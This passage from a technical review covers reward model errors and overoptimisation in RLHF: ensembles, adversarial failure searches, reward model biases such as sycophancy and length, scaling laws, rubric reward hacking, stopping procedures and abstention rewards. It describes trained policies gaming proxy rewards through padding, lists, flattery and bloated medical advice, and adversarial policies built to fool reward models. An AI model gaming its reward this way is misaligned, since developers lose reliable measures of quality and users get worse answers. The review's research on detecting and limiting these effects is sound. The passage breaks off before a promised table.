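The same arithmetic gives the number of independent models that an ensemble is equivalent to. For $J$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, that number is $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises the number above two. In an audit of models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were equivalent to about 1.5. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that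 judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by every model.

### Experiments with ensembles

The first test was encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold reward. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its choices, with and without 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate human disagreement. They looked for overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

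In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to 30% higher than the average single model's, or up to 75% higher with noisy labels. The minimum and the penalised mean (with the variance as the penalty) showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the penalised mean reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

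Disagreement among the five models was also useful for monitoring. When the policy trained against their mean with noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times over the run, compared with about 20% when the reward included the penalty. A developer could plot this variance without a gold reward.

The random flips, however, gave the five models no common mistake to learn. Real raters who like long answers do.

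Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained the same language model from five different seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Accuracy on held-out comparisons varied by only about a percentage point across the 25. Yet when picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. Held-out accuracy, the obvious check for imitation error, is therefore a poor predictor of which response a reward model will select.

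Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble with varied pretraining worked better. On a Reddit summarisation task with the largest reward models, the responses it chose beat the starting policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. Of the rules for combining the models' scores, taking the minimum did worst overall, and taking the mean was usually at or near the top.

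Those figures rely on the judgments of a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on those comparisons revealed more cases in which output got worse as the policy moved away from its starting point. The larger reward model apparently shared some of the errors it was meant to catch.

The whole ensemble rewarded certain habits. After training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the source. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. In each case, the individual reward models behaved much like the ensemble.

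The lists are the most troubling case. They made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data, so nobody auditing the comparisons would have found a preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

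Later results mostly agree. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdicts of several language models at first improved at school mathematics. Its accuracy then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the policy had learned patterns of reasoning that got favorable verdicts from most of the evaluators even when the solution was wrong. On similar problems, Afrin and Shihab compared the plain mean of the judges' scores with five more elaborate ways of combining them, none of which clearly selected better answers. Five judges selected slightly better answers than one. However, their generator solved only 3% of the problems, so the comparison could have missed real differences between the rules.

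There is also evidence that the penalty is too crude. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on responses that a second policy had written to widen the gap. A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, while penalizing every small one mainly adds noise to training.

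### Warnings that don't need a full ensemble

Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of this kind, lists designs that need less, in which the members share one pretrained model and differ only in a small output layer or adapter. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three output layers and found that this also reduced overoptimisation. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that members that share their pretraining are too alike, so these designs save compute by reducing the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

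A single reward model can also output a range. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one to predict several quantiles of the reward, using the median as the score and the distance between an upper and a lower quantile as the uncertainty. It then adjusts the interval's width on held-out data so that the interval covers the reward at the intended rate. The held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, so a bias the raters share would leave the interval narrow and around the wrong value.

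For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the reward that is larger the less typical a response is of the starting policy. This could catch response C if C were far longer than anything the starting policy usually writes, even though all five reward models agree about it. However, an unusually good answer may also look atypical and be penalized.

### Searching for failures on purpose

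A developer can search for a reward model's mistakes instead of waiting for the policy to find them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that builds misjudged responses one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To find good responses that score too low, REFORM starts with a policy trained on the raters' preferences. At each step, it selects from the policy's most likely next tokens to keep the reward low and the text fluent. The response should still be good because every token comes from a policy that writes good answers. To find bad responses that score too high, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed labels and selects tokens that raise the reward.

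A response counts as a failure if it is a good variant that scores below the bad original, or a bad variant that scores above the good original. Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They added the failures to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the reward model. This increased the HH-RLHF data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

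The retrained models performed better, on average, when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled them, but slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on a second dataset. The search was most useful for finding good responses with low scores, which random edits and prompts about known attributes mostly missed.

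Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, looks for a reward model's errors by comparing its scores with those of a second reward model. It trains an adversarial policy to write responses that the target model scores above its usual level and the second model scores as low as possible. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

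The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an adversarial one as the loser, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Reinforcement learning against the new reward model could then run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit it. The reward model may still have errors that the attack misses, because the adversarial policy gains nothing from a response that fools both models.

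REFORM can also miss errors in its labels, because it assumes that a policy trained on the raters' preferences writes good answers. If the raters like flattery, that policy will flatter, and the search will record a failure wherever the reward model gives flattery a low score. Retraining on those failures would then strengthen the raters' bias in the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the discovered responses, which would help only if those people don't share that bias.

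Both searches find examples but don't explain them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to do so. It used 50 scored pairs to derive six candidate ways a policy might exploit a reward model, and checked them against edited versions of the responses. Fine-tuning three reward models on data that targeted these mechanisms improved their results on two bias benchmarks and left their general accuracy largely intact.

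### Biases in current reward models

The audit by Fein and colleagues suggests that these methods still have many failures to uncover. The researchers kept only the questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, including 31% for the model that led a standard benchmark. Another model nearly always preferred the user's answer when it was right, but also did so 58% of the time when it was wrong. Useful and harmful agreement seem to be linked in these models, which would explain why the researchers couldn't remove one without damaging the other.

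Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can overshoot. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, about 170 words long, and had a language model pad them to about 480. The newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Deleting the direction for length, as described earlier, raised accuracy in a best-of-64 test only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias was probably not the main limit on accuracy.

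Two further biases had not been described in reward models before. Scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list, with deviations of 2 to 28% depending on the reward model. The reward models also responded to the writing style of particular language models. The average correlation between reward and style was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A policy from a favoured model family could therefore earn reward for its style. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than chance in the hardest setting, which controls for style.

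An ensemble of these five models would probably disagree about a padded answer, since the older one rewards length and several of the others don't. It would give less warning about a confident mistake, because all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

### Which failures each method can show

| Failure | Disagreement in an ensemble | Penalty for atypical responses | Adversarial search | Test pairs with known answers |
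|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some reward models overrate a strange response | Yes | Yes, if it is atypical for the starting policy | Yes | Only if the developer anticipated it |
| All of them extrapolate wrongly in the same way | No | Yes, on the same condition | REFORM can; Adv-RM cannot if its second model is fooled too | Only if the developer anticipated it |
| All of them have learned the raters' own mistake | No | No, if the response looks ordinary | No, unless better-informed people relabel the results | Yes |

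Only the last column brings in information from outside the comparisons, and that information has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures are better than one because independent noise in the two cancels, but finding two is difficult. Their two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Even on mathematics, where one measure was an exact check of the answer, 80 pairs of responses gave a guarantee too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a tight one would take about 100,000 pairs.

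## Deciding how hard to optimise against the reward

Every reward model has errors that its developer hasn't found. The harm they do depends on the optimisation pressure, which the developer sets through $\beta$, the number of samples in best-of-n or the length of a training run. The policy gains little from the raters' judgements if the pressure is too low, but too much pressure causes overoptimisation, and the gold reward falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

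### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and defined its score as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both its score and the gold score.

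They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The square root is a natural choice because the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect reward model would give gains that grow only in proportion to $d$. The gold reward, measured as a gain over the starting policy, fitted two curves:

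$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ controls the early rise and $b$ controls the later decline. Both depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

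Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ with a height of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\ln d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ with a height of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-n behaves as follows.

| Responses drawn ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
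|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 0.94 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

Drawing 22,000 responses gives about the same quality as drawing six, although the proxy reward rises throughout the table. The peak is also flat, so the developer doesn't need to find it exactly. Any $n$ between 25 and 1,400 loses at most about 6% of the best possible gain.

In reinforcement learning, the peak is harder to predict from early results because its location depends exponentially on $a/b$. The same coefficients would put the peak at $d = 20$, or 403 nats, but if $b$ were 10% larger, it would be at 195 nats. The same 10% error in $b$ moves the best-of-n peak only from 4.0 to 3.3 nats. A budget found with one method also doesn't transfer to the other, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

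These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues show the responses to one riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 responses was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A developer who used only a handful of prompts to decide how hard to optimise could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

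### Why noise alone doesn't cause a fall

Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. If a response has a proxy score of $c$, its expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

When quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, with the other point due to noise. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, makes the proxy reward overstate the gain. It can't make the gold reward fall, because the fraction is positive and doesn't change with the score. Gao and colleagues show that the result also holds approximately for small, bounded noise of any distribution.

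They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, an effect known as extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would keep rewarding length even after it stopped helping.

A calculation shows how this produces a peak. Suppose quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and one response in 1,000 triggers a fault in the reward model. Such a response has a true quality of −1 but a proxy score of 10, far above that of any ordinary response.

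| Responses drawn ($n$) | Chance that a faulty one is among them | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 99% | −0.98 |

The fault lowers the gold reward by only about 0.04 at $n = 16$, so a developer who tested at that level would see almost nothing wrong. At $n = 5{,}000$, the reward model nearly always selects a faulty response.

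Gao and colleagues also mention causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length doesn't make an answer informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that the fitted curves might not hold for models that can.

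### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the size grew. A larger reward model therefore helped mostly by delaying and softening the decline.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more comparisons lowered the loss more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 nats, close to the 0.693 expected from chance, and four passes gave 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

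Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the experiment with newer models and proposes one. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which means each doubling of the data raised it by less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$, although plain $\ln M$ did almost as well at 99.0%.

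Their theory also gives a rule for the KL budget, which should grow like $\ln(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means drawing ten times as many responses. But the gain they can guarantee stops rising once the budget reaches about $\ln(p\sqrt{M})$. That limit grows half as fast with the data, so a cautious developer might add 1.15 nats instead. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real task, the rule helps a developer adjust an existing budget but not set the first one. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses from fixed pools without training a policy, and they have not tested the rule on human preferences.

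The evidence is mixed on whether larger policies peak sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies to write stories, with language models judging pairs of responses. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. The results may be compatible, since the first peaks are measured in KL divergence and the second in training steps. Either way, a developer who moves to a larger policy can't assume that the old stopping point still works.

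A judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons also does not show how far to optimise against it. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges trained to give only a verdict, yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Even within a single training run, a judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge saved at 82.3%. A possible reason, given in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), is that performance depends on the reward's accuracy among the best responses, while overall accuracy averages over all responses. A short training run scored with gold labels is therefore a better way to choose between judges.

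### The KL penalty and repeated rounds

The usual safeguard against overoptimisation is the KL penalty in the training objective. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, as early stopping would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

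*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice discussed below, similarly found that a stronger penalty restored the quality lost in training only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector found signs of overoptimisation gave better results than a KL penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model, as judged by GPT-4.

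A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues weakened it in steps by a total factor of 50, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, which rates players from head-to-head results. The KL divergence at those peaks was below 1 nat, so these policies had probably not reached the point where the gold reward starts to fall.

Another option is to optimise in rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model before each one. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives a total of

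$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b \ln k)$$

Running $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold reward. Going from one round to three adds $1.10\,bd$, but going from three to five adds only $0.51\,bd$. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also showed improvements levelling off after three rounds, with some overoptimisation remaining.

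### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation and related methods might be expected to prevent overoptimisation because they give the policy no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on a summarisation task, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of regularisation. They used GPT-4's preference for the policy's summary over a human-written one as the gold reward.

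The gold reward rose and then fell with all three methods. Under weak regularisation, the policy usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy deteriorated almost at once, and the largest was the most robust. The formula $d(a - b\ln d)$ fitted these results well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Neither the training loss nor accuracy on the comparisons predicted the quality of the summaries, so a developer couldn't have found the peak from the training statistics.

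Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons that don't determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the starting policy gives equally often. Raters compare the first two responses twice and prefer each one once. The loss is then lowest whenever those two are equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and gives 98% to the third response, which no rater saw. In a small simulation, training moved probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

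### Rubric-based rewards

Many developers now use rubric-based rewards for tasks where a program can't check the answer. A rubric is a checklist written for one prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect than a single score does, but recent measurements show the same rise and fall.

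In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with an inexpensive judge. Every 20 steps they also graded responses to a separate set of medical prompts with a stronger judge from another company. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. On science questions the fall was much steeper, about 22 points from the peak by step 600.

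Part of the problem is that the training judge makes mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak training judge and a strong one against a panel of three leading models. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors were accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

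The rubric can fail even when the judge applies it correctly. In medicine, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when the panel followed the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without them. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing everything an answer should avoid is much harder.

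Adding up the criteria also lets a response make up for missing the crucial one by meeting several easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on medical rubrics raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

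The researchers could predict some of this before training by editing the untrained policy's answers and rescoring them. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This check takes little enough compute to run on any rubric. Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if a response meets every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's 54.1.

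Yang and colleagues instead removed a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would be rewarded every time. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, this raised the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. Peak scores differed much less, at 69.8% against 67.5% in science and 31.5% against 31.2% in medicine, and scores still fell afterwards. The method therefore mostly helps developers who stop training too late. In legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found the same trade-off between optimisation and quality, but part of the decline there came from a switch in the policy's mode of output rather than a loss of ability.

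### A stopping procedure

In all of these experiments, a second measurement revealed the peak while the training reward gave no sign of it. A developer can turn this into a procedure:

1. Before training, choose a gold measure and about 300 prompts, and keep both out of the training signal.
2. Save the policy at regular intervals and record its proxy reward and KL divergence.
3. At each checkpoint, have the current policy answer the prompts, and collect new gold labels for those answers. Labels on earlier answers don't show what the policy has learned since.
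4. Stop when the gold reward has stayed below its best value for several checkpoints by more than the measurement error.
5. Keep the best checkpoint rather than the last, and measure it again on new prompts.

For best-of-$n$, the developer can sample one large pool of responses per prompt, label them all, and use those labels to estimate the gold reward for every smaller $n$.

The number of prompts determines how small a drop in gold reward the developer can detect. Suppose the difference in gold reward between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 300 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.058. In the first table, the drop from 1.00 to 0.75 is more than four standard errors, but the drop from 1.00 to 0.94 is only about one. Detecting the smaller drop at two standard errors would take roughly 1,000 prompts. The extra prompts are seldom worth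 adding, because a drop too small to detect without them does little damage.

The last step guards against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by luck. If 24 checkpoints were equally good and each had an independent error of 0.058, the best-looking one would appear about 0.11 better than it was. The more checkpoints and settings a developer compares, the more they optimise against the gold measure itself.

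The cost depends on who supplies the labels. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so using it throughout would multiply the grading bill by 20. If training grades 512 responses per step, using the stronger judge on 300 responses every 20 steps would add about 59% to the bill. Human experts cost far more. At five minutes per answer, grading 300 answers at each of 24 checkpoints would take them 600 hours.

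A developer can reduce that cost by using a cheaper signal to choose which checkpoints to label. One such signal is disagreement within an ensemble. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another for rubric-based rewards. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities the policy assigns them with and without the rubric. The gap between these probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Measuring the gap requires no outside judge, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

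Stopping rules that ignore quality do much worse than a rule based on evaluation scores. In *EvalStop* (2026), which compared several rules for ending training jobs, the evaluation-based rule stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimised. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off stopped only 38.3% of the overoptimised runs, along with 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule that ended training at a fixed point stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs.

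### When the gold reward is wrong

The procedure can't detect errors in its own gold measure. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition, so their curves show only the effect of imitation error. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. If a developer gets gold labels from the same raters who labelled the reward model's training data, working under the same conditions, the procedure will catch a policy that exploits the reward model but not one that exploits the raters.

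Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias can't create a false peak, because the bias shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. But a judge's errors can change as the policy changes. If the judge overrates long answers and the policy writes longer ones at every checkpoint, the error grows and can hide a real decline. A judge that penalises length too heavily could show a false decline. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked which criteria the training judge had wrongly accepted and whether the policy's answers had become formulaic.

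The story-writing experiment shows how much a learned gold reward can miss. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes on stories written by people. But in one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The researchers also used a different model to compare the policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking.

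Two capable judges can disagree about whether training helped. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models from different companies compared answers from before and after training, without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy. In science, one judge preferred the untrained policy in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%, so the choice of judge would have determined whether a developer continued training or stopped. Running two unrelated judges at a few checkpoints takes little compute and can reveal such a conflict. The disputed answers are the ones most worth sending to human experts.

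## Rewarding a model for reporting its doubts and mistakes

Expert time is the most expensive part of the checks described so far, and a developer could use it better if the policy marked its own doubtful answers. Models have some of the information needed to do this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a model's internal activations help predict whether its statements are accurate. However, the usual scoring methods encourage the policy to hide its doubts.

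### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the policy has a chance $q$ of being right, a guess earns $q$ on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

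In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. This scoring affects which models look best. In their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

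The same paper tests a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who selects for accuracy would reject the remedy.

Learned rewards can have the same fault, as Fein and colleagues found with correct answers that opened by admitting uncertainty.

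### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, while the 2026 paper gives 3.) A policy with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

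Stating the threshold matters because a medical service and a quiz app need different levels of caution. If the threshold is hidden, no single policy is best for both unless it always answers correctly.

Several groups have trained models with rewards of this kind. *TruthRL* (2025) deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at one half. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a full point for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty. A policy could get a perfect score under that reward by never answering, but the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual benchmark and 27.5% in a science benchmark. The paper's explanation is that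 keeping the correct answers changed the model's behaviour least. If so, the starting policy limited abstention rather than the reward, and that limit might not hold under much stronger optimisation.

A model can also settle on abstaining too early in training. Many algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so an abstention in such a group gets the highest reward. *KARL* (2026) found that, under a fixed reward, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated early training and drove the model into an "abstention trap" before it had explored correct answers.

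### One policy for many thresholds

Training one policy to follow whatever threshold the prompt states is harder than it looks from the formula. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier, but the rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

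Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. Without division by the group's standard deviation, each abstention would have an advantage of 0.75 at the lower threshold and 6.75 at the higher one. With the division, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58 at both thresholds, so the policy gets the same push towards abstaining. He et al. found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the division removed most of the direct signal about the threshold.

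After they dropped the division, the highest thresholds could dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. So they multiplied all rewards at a given threshold by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering is worthwhile.

With these changes, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested at the top threshold. A developer could use the threshold to make the model more cautious, but not to guarantee a level of accuracy.

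### Scoring the stated confidence

A decision to answer or abstain shows only which side of a threshold the policy is on. A stated probability is more informative, as long as the reward makes the true probability the best one to report. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, their reward is

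$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

When the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when $c = q$. If the true chance of being right is 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while reporting certainty earns 0.20. The other term, $q^2$, grows with the chance of being right, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right given its information.

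The balance between correctness and squared error matters. The table shows the average reward for a policy that reports its confidence honestly, under three versions of the reward.

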